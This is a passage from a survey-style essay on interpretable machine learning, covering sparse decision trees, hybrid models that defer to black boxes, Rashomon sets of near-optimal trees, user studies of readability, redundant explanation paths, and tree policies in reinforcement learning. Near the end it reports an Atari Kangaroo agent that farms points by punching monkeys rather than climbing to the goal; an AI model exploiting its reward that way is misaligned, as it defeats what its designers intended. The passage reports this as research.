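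More broadly, she distinguishes a static dataset from the whole process of data science. In a benchmark, the rows, features and labels are fixed, and each algorithm gets one attempt. Restricting the model to a small tree can then lower the best possible training accuracy but cannot raise it. In practice, analysts inspect a model, correct the data and try again. Suppose a small tree predicts readmission to hospital from whether a discharge form is missing. The analyst notices this, learns that one ward uploads its forms late, and repairs the records. The next model may be more accurate than a black box trained on the faulty data. In their survey, Rudin and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the whole process is considered.

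Van der Linden and colleagues similarly recommend that a domain expert select or construct a few meaningful features over several rounds, instead of passing every column to the algorithm.

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, see a tension between interpretability and accuracy because small trees and rule lists cannot express complicated relations. They are right about any fixed dataset whose true pattern is complicated, though there are theoretical reasons to think that simple accurate models often exist.

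Rudin's process argument is also incomplete, because once the analyst has repaired the hospital's records, anyone can train a boosted ensemble on them. The comparison is then between two models trained on the same static data. The small tree has a lasting advantage only if new faults keep appearing after deployment and its readers catch more of them than the ensemble's users do. Benchmarks can't test this because they all use static data. A better test would give several teams the same raw records, restrict half of the teams to interpretable models, and compare the final systems on new cases. Current evidence supports Rudin's claim that there is no universal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but her claim that interpretability tends to improve accuracy over the whole process is mostly untested.

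### Sending hard cases to a black box

A hybrid model lets the user choose how much accuracy to trade for readability. Some leaves of a partially interpretable tree give a prediction, and others send the case to a black box. Earlier researchers had built such hybrids from linear models and decision rules. Schwartz and colleagues extend them to trees by minimising

(errors ÷ *n*) + *c* × (deferred cases ÷ *n*) + λ × leaves

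where the errors include the black box's mistakes on the cases it receives, and *c* is the charge for deferring a case.

Suppose 200 training cases reach a leaf. Predicting the majority class gets 50 wrong, and the black box gets 20 wrong. With *c* = 0.1, deferring to the black box has a loss of 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 40, which is less than 50, so the leaf defers. Raising *c* to 0.2 increases that loss to 60, so the leaf predicts the majority class instead.

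The simplest training method grows an ordinary CART tree and then applies this test to each leaf. Schwartz and colleagues compared it with an exact search based on Branches and with a version of CART that takes deferral into account as it chooses questions. The table gives their average test accuracy on 15 datasets, in percent:

| Share of training cases the tree decides | Exact search | CART, then converted | CART that anticipates deferral |
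|---|---|---|---|
| at least 25% | 86.08 | 85.35 | 85.15 |
| at least 50% | 85.36 | 85.14 | 84.62 |
| at least 75% | 84.13 | 83.93 | 83.01 |

With exact search, requiring the tree to handle at least three quarters of the cases instead of a quarter lowered accuracy by about two points. The choice of algorithm made less difference on average. On a few small datasets the gaps between algorithms reached 10.9 points, but no one method was consistently ahead. The averages leave out the three Monk problems, where exact search did better for the same reason as in the XOR example. Exact search could split each numerical feature only at its median, which may have limited its gains.

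Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit on how much a better tree could help. Suppose CART has found the best tree without deferral, with error rate *R*, and the black box is equally accurate everywhere. Let *m* be the black box's error rate plus *c*. The converted tree can defer every case or none, so its loss is at most the smaller of *R* and *m*. A leaf that predicts the majority class is wrong at most half the time, so deferral can reduce a tree's loss to no less than 2*m* times its original error. The best possible hybrid therefore has a loss of at least 2*mR*. The gap between these two bounds is largest when *m* = *R*, where it equals *R*(1 − 2*R*).

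This limit is 8 points when *R* is 10% and peaks at 12.5 points when *R* is 25%. Both values are far larger than the differences in the table, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why those differences are so small. The guarantee weakens further if the black box is much better in some regions than in others. On artificial data built that way, both methods that took the black box into account beat the converted CART tree.

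Hybrids can also classify images, where a tree over raw pixels would mean little to a reader. Schwartz and colleagues tested one on photographs of 200 bird species. A neural network first detected 112 concepts that people can recognise. A tree of depth eight then either predicted the species from those concepts or deferred to another network that used the pixels. The hybrid was as accurate as a standard model that passes the concepts through a network of about 60,000 parameters, and its tree classified 57% of the photographs. For those photographs, the path through the tree fully explains how the concepts led to the predicted species, but not how the first network detected the concepts. A tree of that depth may also be too large to count as sparse.

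## What should be done when many small trees fit equally well?

An exact search returns one optimal tree, but many others may score almost as well. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) found about a trillion trees within 15% of the best objective for ProPublica's COMPAS records, at a λ of 0.005. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many near-equal models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

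The Rashomon set contains every tree *t* that satisfies

objective(*t*) ≤ (1 + ε) × the lowest objective

where the user chooses the tolerance ε (epsilon). With ε = 0.03, the set contains all trees whose objective is at most 3% above the best.

### Two trees for the same patients

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of going home. It has 1,000 records and two yes-or-no features:

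| Over 75 | Lives alone | Patients | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 300 | 240 |
| yes | no | 100 | 52 |
| no | yes | 100 | 49 |
| no | no | 500 | 50 |

Let λ be 0.01. A tree that splits only on age makes 207 errors, for an objective of 0.207 + 0.02 = 0.227. A tree that splits only on whether the patient lives alone makes 213 errors, for an objective of 0.233. With ε = 0.03 the limit is 0.2338, so both trees are in the Rashomon set. No other tree is, because a tree that splits on both features has at least three leaves and makes at least 207 errors, for an objective of at least 0.237.

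The two trees give different predictions for the 200 patients who are over 75 or live alone, but not both. The age tree is correct for 103 of them and the other tree for 97, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So for one patient in five, the prediction depends on which of two equally defensible trees the hospital uses.

Losing a few records can also change which tree is best. If the hospital lost the records of seven patients who were over 75, lived with someone and returned, the age tree would still make 207 errors, but the other tree would make 206, so an exact search would return the other tree. Xin and colleagues prove that if *K* of the *n* records are lost, the best tree for the remaining data is still in the original Rashomon set, provided that ε is at least 2*K* ÷ (*n* × the lowest objective). For seven patients, an ε of about 6% is enough.

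A doctor who reads the age tree learns exactly how that model makes its predictions. But the doctor may also conclude that living alone is unrelated to returning to hospital, and the other tree shows that this conclusion is unjustified. Reading a single tree is therefore a reliable way to check that model, but a poor way to learn which factors are related to the outcome.

The number of trees in a Rashomon set can exaggerate their variety, though. In the XOR example, the two best trees make the same predictions and differ only in the order of their questions, but they count as two trees. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) therefore also count distinct patterns of predictions.

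### Does a large set contain a simple model?

Semenova and colleagues argue that the more good models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. They call the good models the Rashomon set and measure its size by the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of all models in a class that belong to the set.

Suppose a simple class of *m* models resembles a random sample from a complex class with a Rashomon ratio of *r*. The chance that the simple class contains at least one good model is then about 1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*. If *r* is 1%, a class of 459 simple models has a 99% chance of containing one.

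If the simple class does contain a good model, the analyst can search that class alone and lose little. Let γ be the amount of extra error that still counts as good. With 99% probability, the lowest training error in the simple class is at most

the complex class's lowest true error + γ + √(ln 100 ÷ 2*n*)

With 10,000 training points, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. A small class also limits overfitting, so training error better predicts error on new cases.

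This argument does not guarantee that the simple class contains a good model. "Good" here means good on the whole population, so nobody can check from a data sample whether it does. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that treating the simple class as a random sample of the complex one is artificial, although they think it may resemble how some simple classes are distributed within complex ones.

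Actual ratios are also tiny. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Semenova's group in which even large Rashomon sets make up only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of all models. At that ratio, a class of simple models scattered at random among all models would need about 5 × 10³⁹ members to have a 99% chance of containing a good one, but there are only 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth at most four on 20 features.

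Another version of the argument does not use random sampling. It assumes that every complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly. If so, a large enough region of good models must contain a simple one. The second assumption is more realistic for models with smooth losses. A tree's error count changes in jumps, so it is unclear how well the result applies to trees.

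The evidence from real data is more encouraging. Semenova and colleagues studied 52 datasets, using trees of increasing depth for classification and polynomials of increasing degree for predicting numbers. On every dataset, the best training error fell at first and then levelled off, and the Rashomon ratio began to shrink at that point. Beyond it, enlarging the class of models added many more bad models but hardly improved the best one. The complexity at this turning point was often a good choice for predicting new cases.

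### Why noise favours simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces large Rashomon ratios to noisy labels. Whether someone reoffends within two years, for example, is a noisy label because it depends partly on unrecorded events, such as whether they find a job, and because records contain clerical errors.

The argument starts with the variance of a model's errors, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a model that is wrong with probability *p*. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and noise then flips 20% of the labels at random, its error rate rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%, and the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to new cases. An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice this and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models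 in a simpler class is usually good, so an even simpler model may be among the good ones.

Each step has some support. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees. They also found that simpler model classes had larger Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets, and proved this for trees under certain assumptions. But they aimed to show that each step is reasonable in a natural setting, not that it always holds. Noise also gives less reason to simplify as the dataset grows, because the gap between training error and true error shrinks. Noise can therefore explain why a three-rule list matches COMPAS on a few thousand records, but this does not imply that the list would match it on ten million.

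Semenova and colleagues find that noise also tends to increase pattern diversity, the average difference between the sets of predictions that good models make. So in noisy fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where simple models are most likely to be competitive, good models are also more likely to make different predictions for the same person.

### Listing every good tree

TreeFARMS (Xin et al., 2022) was the first algorithm to list the whole Rashomon set of sparse trees. It runs GOSDT once to find the lowest objective and multiplies this by 1 + ε to get a limit. It then searches again, discarding a group of candidates only if the lower bound on their objective is above the limit, so it keeps trees that tie with the best one or come close to it.

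Storing the trees one by one would take too much memory, so TreeFARMS groups subtrees that have the same objective value. If 1,000 subtrees on the left share one value and 1,000 on the right share another, a single stored pair represents a million trees. On the Monk 2 data, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. A Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees in the same time. Most of the trees found by such alternatives were not good enough to be in the set.

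TreeFARMS users have to guess ε in advance, and too high a guess can produce billions of trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduces SORTeD, which avoids this by listing trees from best to worst, so the user can stop after the first hundred. At each question, SORTeD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each branch. If the left subtrees have objective values of 0.10 and 0.40 and the right subtrees have 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination totals 0.20. Replacing one subtree at a time gives the next candidates, which total 0.42 and 0.50. SORTeD returns the 0.42 combination next and keeps the other for later. It also uses MurTree's shortcut for the last two levels.

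Arslan and colleagues report that SORTeD is up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. In Heile and colleagues' main comparison, SORTeD finished on 22 of the 24 datasets and TreeFARMS on only four, but TreeFARMS was faster on three of those four.

### Approximating the set

RESPLIT, by Babbar and colleagues, gives up completeness for speed. It uses SPLIT to find promising upper parts of the tree, then runs TreeFARMS below each one to find many shallow subtrees. On six datasets, between 53% and 100% of its trees belonged to the true Rashomon set, and most of the others were just outside it.

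PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, relies on a fast method called a proxy, which builds one good tree for any group of data points. The default proxy is a modified LicketySPLIT. PRAXIS also has a budget, the highest total of errors and leaf penalties that a tree may have. The search works as follows:

1. For each possible question, PRAXIS runs the proxy on both branches. If the two costs add up to more than the budget, it discards the question.
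2. Otherwise, it subtracts the right branch's proxy cost from the budget and looks for all left subtrees that cost no more than the remainder. With a budget of 100 and a proxy cost of 40 on the right, the left branch gets 60.
3. It subtracts the cost of the best left subtree from the budget to get the limit for the right branch. If that subtree costs 45, the right branch gets 55.
4. If the right branch turns out to have a subtree that costs only 37, the left branch could have had 63. PRAXIS searches the left branch again with the higher limit, and repeats the exchange until neither limit rises.

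Every question that remains after the first step leads to at least one tree within the budget, so PRAXIS does not spend long on branches that contain no such tree. With the default proxy, its running time is at most proportional to |*R*| × *n* × *k*³ × *d*³, where |*R*| is the size of the Rashomon set, *n* the number of points, *k* the number of features and *d* the depth. The time per tree is polynomial, whereas the other three algorithms take exponential time per tree in the worst case.

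PRAXIS can miss good trees when the proxy overestimates their loss. Suppose the best subtrees under a question have a total loss of 98, but the proxy finds only a combination with a loss of 103. If the budget lies between the two, PRAXIS discards the question and every good tree that uses it there. A larger budget can guarantee that PRAXIS finds every good tree, but the user would have to know how far the proxy can be from the optimum, which generally requires an exact search.

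PRAXIS found nearly all of the true Rashomon set when Heile and colleagues tested it on 22 datasets where an exact method could compute that set. At a λ of 0.02, its average recall, the share of the true set that it found, was 100% on 20 datasets and at least 99.4% on the other two. At a λ of 0.005, which allows larger trees, the lowest average was 98.4%.

The table shows time and peak memory for λ = 0.02, ε = 0.03 and a depth of five. A dash means the algorithm needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB.

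| Dataset | Rows | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.2 GB | 12 s, 0.2 GB | 0.1 s, 0.1 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s, 28.3 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 49 s, 1.0 GB | 0.8 s, 0.3 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 h, 22.0 GB | 43 min, 2.8 GB | 35 s, 0.3 GB |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | – | – | 37 h, 26.6 GB | 50 min, 29.1 GB |
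| Higgs | 11 million | 84 | – | – | – | 40 min, 21.5 GB |

PRAXIS was the fastest on all 24 datasets, though it used slightly more memory than RESPLIT on Madeline. Its recall on Madeline and Higgs is unknown because no exact method finished on those datasets.

### Which features matter across the set?

An analyst who has the whole set of good trees can calculate a feature's importance in each one and report the lowest and highest values. Xin and colleagues did this for a survey about coupons for bars. How often people already went to bars was the most important feature in all the good trees, so a reader can rely on that finding much more than on one from a single tree. In the COMPAS data, features based on prior offences were very important in some good trees.

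These ranges can still mislead when features overlap. In the hospital example, age has no importance in one tree and living alone has none in the other, so both ranges start at zero. Yet every good tree uses one of them, and removing both raises the objective from 0.227 to 0.401. An analyst has to test related features as a group to see this.

A fairly small part of the set may be enough to rank features. Arslan and colleagues ranked features by how much the objective rose when they left each one out, using the best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. Rankings from the best tree agreed closely (a rank correlation of at least 0.7) with those from 10,000 trees on 5 of 29 datasets, and rankings from 100 trees did so on 17. Agreement on the top five features was better, at 19 datasets for the best tree and 26 for the best 100. An approximate set can also work well. Only 53% of RESPLIT's trees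 for a dataset on HIV were in the true set, but its feature importances had a correlation of 0.96 with the exact ones.

### How to choose a tree

Xin and colleagues propose that algorithms should find all the good models and let the user choose. If the hospital doesn't trust its records of who lives alone, it can use the age tree. If it objects to using age, it can use the other tree, which makes six more errors per 1,000 patients. With a larger set, a program can keep only the trees that meet some further condition. Arslan and colleagues scored the ten million most accurate trees for one dataset on equality of opportunity, measured as the difference between two groups in the share of actual positives that the model identifies. They could then see how much accuracy they would lose for each improvement in fairness, without building a new search algorithm for fairness.

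Heile and colleagues say that this approach is particularly useful when people cannot state all their goals in advance. That is plausible for twenty trees, which an expert can read in an afternoon. Nobody can read a million, so the user has to state at least some goals as filters before looking at any trees. A sensible procedure would be to remove trees that break firm requirements, group the rest by their predictions, and show an expert the smallest tree from each of the most different groups. When the good trees give different predictions for a patient, the hospital could also leave the decision to a doctor.

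When many trees fit equally well, a developer can pick one that suits their own interests. A lender could search millions of equally accurate trees for one that passes a fairness test on the available data but still rejects the applicants it would rather avoid. Even an honest developer can be misled, because the tree that looks fairest among millions probably scored well partly by luck. Semenova and colleagues note a connection between Rashomon sets (sets of models that fit about equally well) and p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives the desired result.

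Even without listing the Rashomon set, a developer can try different penalties, thresholds and random samples until a suitable tree appears, and an outsider who sees only the final tree cannot tell that this happened. An auditor with the data and the Rashomon set can check whether an equally accurate tree would have treated a group better, and ask why the developer did not use it. The developer should therefore fix the selection criteria before seeing the trees, and test the chosen tree on data not used to choose it.

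Auditors should also know which algorithm produced the set. An exact algorithm can prove that no tree within the tolerance avoids a particular feature or meets a particular fairness limit. PRAXIS can't prove this, because one of the few trees it missed may do so. Even an exact set covers only the features and thresholds that the developer supplied, so a developer can hide a better tree by leaving out a feature it needs.

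## Do people understand small trees and rule lists?

People can usually work out what a small tree or rule set predicts, although they make more mistakes than the model's small size would suggest. It is less clear whether reading a model helps them notice its errors or decide when to rely on it. These abilities need separate tests, because someone can follow every step of a calculation without realising that the answer is absurd.

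### Working out a prediction

Smaller trees seem easier to understand. Babbar and colleagues cite two user studies to justify measuring a tree by its number of leaves. In 2016, Piltaver and colleagues found that a tree's sparsity correlated strongly with how well people understood it. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues found that people rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable. Among trees with the same number of leaves, people rated deep ones as more interpretable than shallow ones.

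The result on depth is surprising, but a deep tree with few leaves is lopsided, so many cases may reach a leaf after only a few questions. In a tree with eight leaves and three full levels, every case takes three questions. If the eight leaves are instead arranged along a single chain of seven questions, the average is about two when half of the remaining cases leave at each question, and 4.4 when cases are spread evenly over the leaves. This might explain the ratings, though ratings only measure how clear a tree seems to someone.

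The form of the model also matters, but results conflict. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested several kinds of classifier on a credit-scoring task. People preferred decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, and were more accurate with them than with the alternatives. However, Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found that people preferred trees to tables in games.

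Lage and colleagues ran their own experiments to find out which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, mostly because the rest failed the practice questions. Participants read decision sets about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation against the rules, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer:

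| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions, length in only one, and repetition in neither. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's conditions every time than when the rules defined it once and then used its name. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants may have coped with harder rules by taking longer. Participants were slower and less accurate when answering questions about a changed fact than when working out a recommendation.

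A more recent experiment compared trees with linear formulas, which multiply each measurement by a weight and add the results. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six measurements and asked 340 people to predict the networks' answers. Some participants learned from a tree of depth two or three that approximated the network, some from a formula, and some from both. Each person answered some questions with the explanation in view and some from memory.

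With the tree in view, participants correctly predicted the network's output 74.8% of the time for wine and 78.7% for mushrooms. Guessing would have scored 50%. Following the tree perfectly would have scored 90%, because the researchers chose cases on which the tree and the network agreed that often. Participants fell 11 to 15 points short of that, even with only two or three questions to answer. Some may have deliberately departed from the tree because they had seen it disagree with the network. But the researchers had excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test, so the general public might do worse.

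When participants could not see the tree, their accuracy fell to 63.9% for both wine and mushrooms. In an earlier round of interviews, one student recalled a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72. These results are weak evidence that a doctor could not memorise a short model, because a doctor would have far more practice. The formula was easier to remember, and participants who had learned it scored about the same whether or not they could see it.

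Neither the tree nor the formula was better overall. People working from memory did better with the formula on the wine data (72.3%), while people with the explanation in view did worse with the formula on the mushroom data (65.6%). Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the mushroom data suited trees because its patterns were less linear, and its tree was also slightly smaller.

Participants also had to change one measurement so that the network's answer changed. On wine, they succeeded 26.8% of the time with the tree and 43.6% with the formula, and on mushrooms there was no significant difference. The tree scored low partly because it was a post-hoc explanation, and crossing a threshold in it need not change the answer of the network it approximates. If the tree made the predictions itself, a reader who traced the new path correctly would always know the result. Readers could still choose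 a change that doesn't work, though. Students in the interviews often changed the answer to the first question on the path, which can lead to a different leaf with the same prediction.

### Noticing a mistake

The best evidence on whether people notice a model's mistakes comes from experiments with a linear formula, so it may not fully apply to trees. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula and others saw a black box. All groups saw the same apartments and nearly always the same predictions, so differences in how the groups responded came from how the researchers presented the model.

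In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than those who saw a black box. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

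Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Two later experiments support this. When participants had to estimate every price before seeing the model, those with the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. A hospital using a tree could likewise ask doctors for their own judgement first and flag unusual patients. These remedies might matter even more for trees than for formulas, because a reader who follows one path has no reason to look at the features it leaves out.

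These experiments tested whether members of the public could spot one bad prediction. Rudin's case for interpretable models depends more on experts finding faults in the whole model, such as predicting readmission from a missing form. An analyst with a week to study a tree can examine it much more closely than someone pricing twelve apartments online.

### Relying on the model when it is right

Appropriate trust means following a model when it is likely to be more accurate than your own judgement, and overruling it when it is not. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. People who saw the two-feature formula departed from its predictions about as much as people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though they reported slightly more confidence in the model in the first experiment.

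In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed them least and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that showing people how a model works is more useful when the model is small.

People can trust a system too much. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations avoided this but reduced trust.

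### Tests that a prediction does not need

Even a reader who follows a tree perfectly can misunderstand the reason for a prediction. In the Broward County tree, a 19-year-old man with two prior offences follows the path "three or fewer priors", "aged 18–20" and "male" to "arrest". The tree predicts arrest for every man aged 18–20, because anyone with more than three priors goes straight to an "arrest" leaf. "Aged 18–20 and male" is therefore a sufficient reason, meaning that it guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. A reader who took the whole path as the reason would wrongly think that the man's short record counted towards the prediction.

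Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if some of its tests are unnecessary in this way. Their 2022 paper, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, measured how common such paths are. Across 67 datasets, an average of 32% of paths were redundant in trees from one learning program and 47% in trees from another. Optimal trees have the same problem. In four published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, 55% to 75% of paths were redundant, including five of the nine paths in GOSDT's tree for Monk 2. One path had five tests when two were enough.

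For some problems, no tree can avoid redundancy. Suppose a hospital alerts a doctor if a patient has any of ten warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, "yes" leads to an alert and "no" leaves the same problem with nine signs. The tree is therefore a chain, and the last alert comes after nine "no" answers and one "yes", even though that "yes" is a sufficient reason by itself. A decision set avoids this with ten rules of one condition each.

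Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. But they also show that a computer can shorten the explanations quickly. The method takes each test on the path in turn, temporarily drops it, and checks whether a case that meets the remaining conditions could reach a leaf with a different prediction. For the man of 19, it works as follows:

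1. It drops "three or fewer priors". Both branches of that question still lead men aged 18–20 to "arrest", so it removes the test for good.
2. It drops "aged 18–20". A man of 40 with no priors would reach "no arrest", so it puts the test back.
3. It drops "male". A woman of 19 with no priors would reach "no arrest", so it puts this test back too.

The number of steps is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. For one of the programs, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. A related method quickly lists the sets of features that would have to change to alter the prediction. In this example, changing the man's age or sex could alter the prediction, but changing his number of priors could not.

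The resulting reason is irreducible, meaning no remaining test can be removed, but another reason may be shorter. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard. A path may also have many irreducible reasons. One path of ten tests had 39, each with two to four tests, so someone still has to choose which one to show.

This weakens the claim that trees are self-explanatory, though it does not make them as opaque as black boxes. The path is still an exact record of the computation, and the shorter reason is provably correct for every input, unlike the approximations that Rudin objects to. Someone with the whole Broward County tree can also see where the other branches lead. The risk is greater for someone who sees only their own path, such as a rejected loan applicant, so a lender should give them the shorter reason.

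### Rules that depend on earlier rules

A reader of a rule list can make the opposite mistake and leave out conditions that matter. The third rule in a list applies only if the first two have failed, so its full condition is

(its own conditions) and not (rule 1) and not (rule 2)

Ignoring the earlier rules causes errors only when one of them makes a different prediction. An exception for people over 60 at the top of the Broward County list would cause such errors, but in the original list only the final "else" depends on earlier rules in this way. For a 40-year-old woman with one prior, "over 23 with three or fewer priors" is a sufficient reason, because her age alone rules out the first two rules. In longer lists, a single condition may not rule out several rules at once. A rule with two conditions fails if either is false, so there are 1,024 ways to choose one false condition from each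 of ten such rules.

This may be why Lakkaraju and colleagues found in 2016 that people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists, a result that Lage and colleagues cite.

### What a leaf count leaves out

The regularised objective adds the same penalty λ for every leaf, but some questions are much harder to use than others. In the alien experiments, a new concept slowed readers down about as much as five or six extra lines. A four-leaf tree that tests for "high metabolic risk", with a definition on another page, may take longer to use than an eight-leaf tree that tests age and weight. A modeller could add a larger penalty for questions that need a definition, and an exact search such as STreeD could include it because it depends only on the question. The right penalty would depend on the reader, since a cardiologist does not need to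 look up "heart failure". For a policy, a leaf count misses even more, because the reader also has to work out what happens after each action.

Penalizing a tree's size won't make it understandable if its features mean nothing to the reader or if it leaves out facts the reader considers important. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson as evidence that larger models are sometimes more interpretable.

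## Why is a policy harder to interpret than a classifier?

A tree policy is as easy to follow as a tree classifier, but its outputs are harder to check. A reader can compare a classifier's prediction for a patient with what happened to that patient. A policy's action has no recorded answer to compare it with, because whether it was right depends on what the agent does next and how the environment responds.

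### An action is right because of what follows it

In Cart-Pole, a leaf marked "push left" doesn't show why the pole stays up, which depends on the whole series of pushes.

In a simplified version, without gravity or limits on the cart's position, each push to the right makes the pole swing to the left faster by 1° per step, and each push to the left does the reverse. The pole starts at rest, leaning 2° to the right. One tree has a single question and pushes towards the side on which the pole leans. The other has three questions. It pushes left if the pole is swinging left and right if the pole is swinging right. If the pole is still, it pushes right when the pole leans right and left otherwise. The table shows how far the pole leans to the right, in degrees:

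| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-question tree | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Three-question tree | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the first push, the pole leans 1° to the right and is already swinging back. The one-question tree pushes right again, which looks sensible, and the pole overshoots and keeps swinging. The three-question tree pushes left, away from the lean, and keeps the pole within 1° of upright from then on, even though that push looks like a mistake.

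To see this, a reader has to work through several steps using a model of how the pole moves, which the tree does not contain. Glanois and colleagues therefore want the transition model to be readable too.

### The states depend on the policy

A policy affects which states the agent meets next, whereas a hospital's choice of classifier doesn't change which patients arrive. A single bad action can therefore take the agent to a state its designers never considered. If a policy has a 1% chance of choosing a bad action at each step, the chance of at least one bad action over 200 steps is about 87%, and the states that follow it may be unfamiliar.

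Two policies can also behave identically until the task changes. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to copy an optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs before running out of fuel. The networks had the same training data but different random starting weights. A model checker, which works out every possible course of events and its probability, showed that 82 of the networks always completed the five jobs and behaved identically in doing so.

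Gross and colleagues tested five of these networks on longer tasks. With seven jobs, one network always succeeded, two always failed, and the other two succeeded 94% and 18% of the time. With nine jobs, all five failed, although an optimal policy can complete ten. The networks already differed in how they would act in states that the shorter task never produced.

A reader could at least inspect a tree's actions in those states, since every possible state leads to some leaf. But the reader would have to know which leaves to check, and frequency of use is a poor guide. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify tree policies by removing the parts that the agent visits least. They found that some rarely visited parts were crucial to the reward, so their method runs the policy again after each cut and rejects the cut if the reward falls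 too far. In a classifier, the penalty λ removes any leaf that helps too few training points, but the same rule applied to a policy could remove the leaf that stops a robot from falling over.

### The action does not reveal the aim

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) analyses a one-dimensional version of Cart-Pole, in which the agent moves left or right along a row of states. The agent earns +1 in each of two neighbouring states inside the row, and the episode ends if it reaches either end. The optimal tree has one test. If the agent is to the left of the midpoint between the two rewarded states, it moves right, and otherwise it moves left.

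Suppose the designer instead gave no reward inside the row and a penalty of −1 at each end. The same tree would be optimal, because an agent following it never reaches an end. So a reader cannot tell from the tree whether the agent was meant to seek the middle or to avoid the ends. This matters if someone later makes one end safe, because an agent that only needs to avoid penalties would no longer have a reason to turn back from that end.

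The reward may also differ from what the designers wanted. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an example from the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there. A leaf marked "punch" looks like reasonable self-defence on the way up. The reader has to look at the reward, or watch a whole episode, to learn that the agent isn't going up. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance to the joey, their agents completed the level.

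### From pixels to objects

A tree that plays a video game directly from the screen would be unreadable even if it were small, as would a classifier that judges photographs by three pixels.

Delfosse and colleagues deal with this by extracting objects before choosing an action. They call their agents successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, because all the information must pass through layers of concepts that people can name:

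1. An extractor lists the objects in recent frames, with properties such as type, position, size and colour.
2. Fixed functions, which people choose in advance, calculate relations such as the horizontal distance between two objects, or an object's speed.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these objects and relations. A distillation algorithm called VIPER then turns the network into a tree, which plays the game.

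In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

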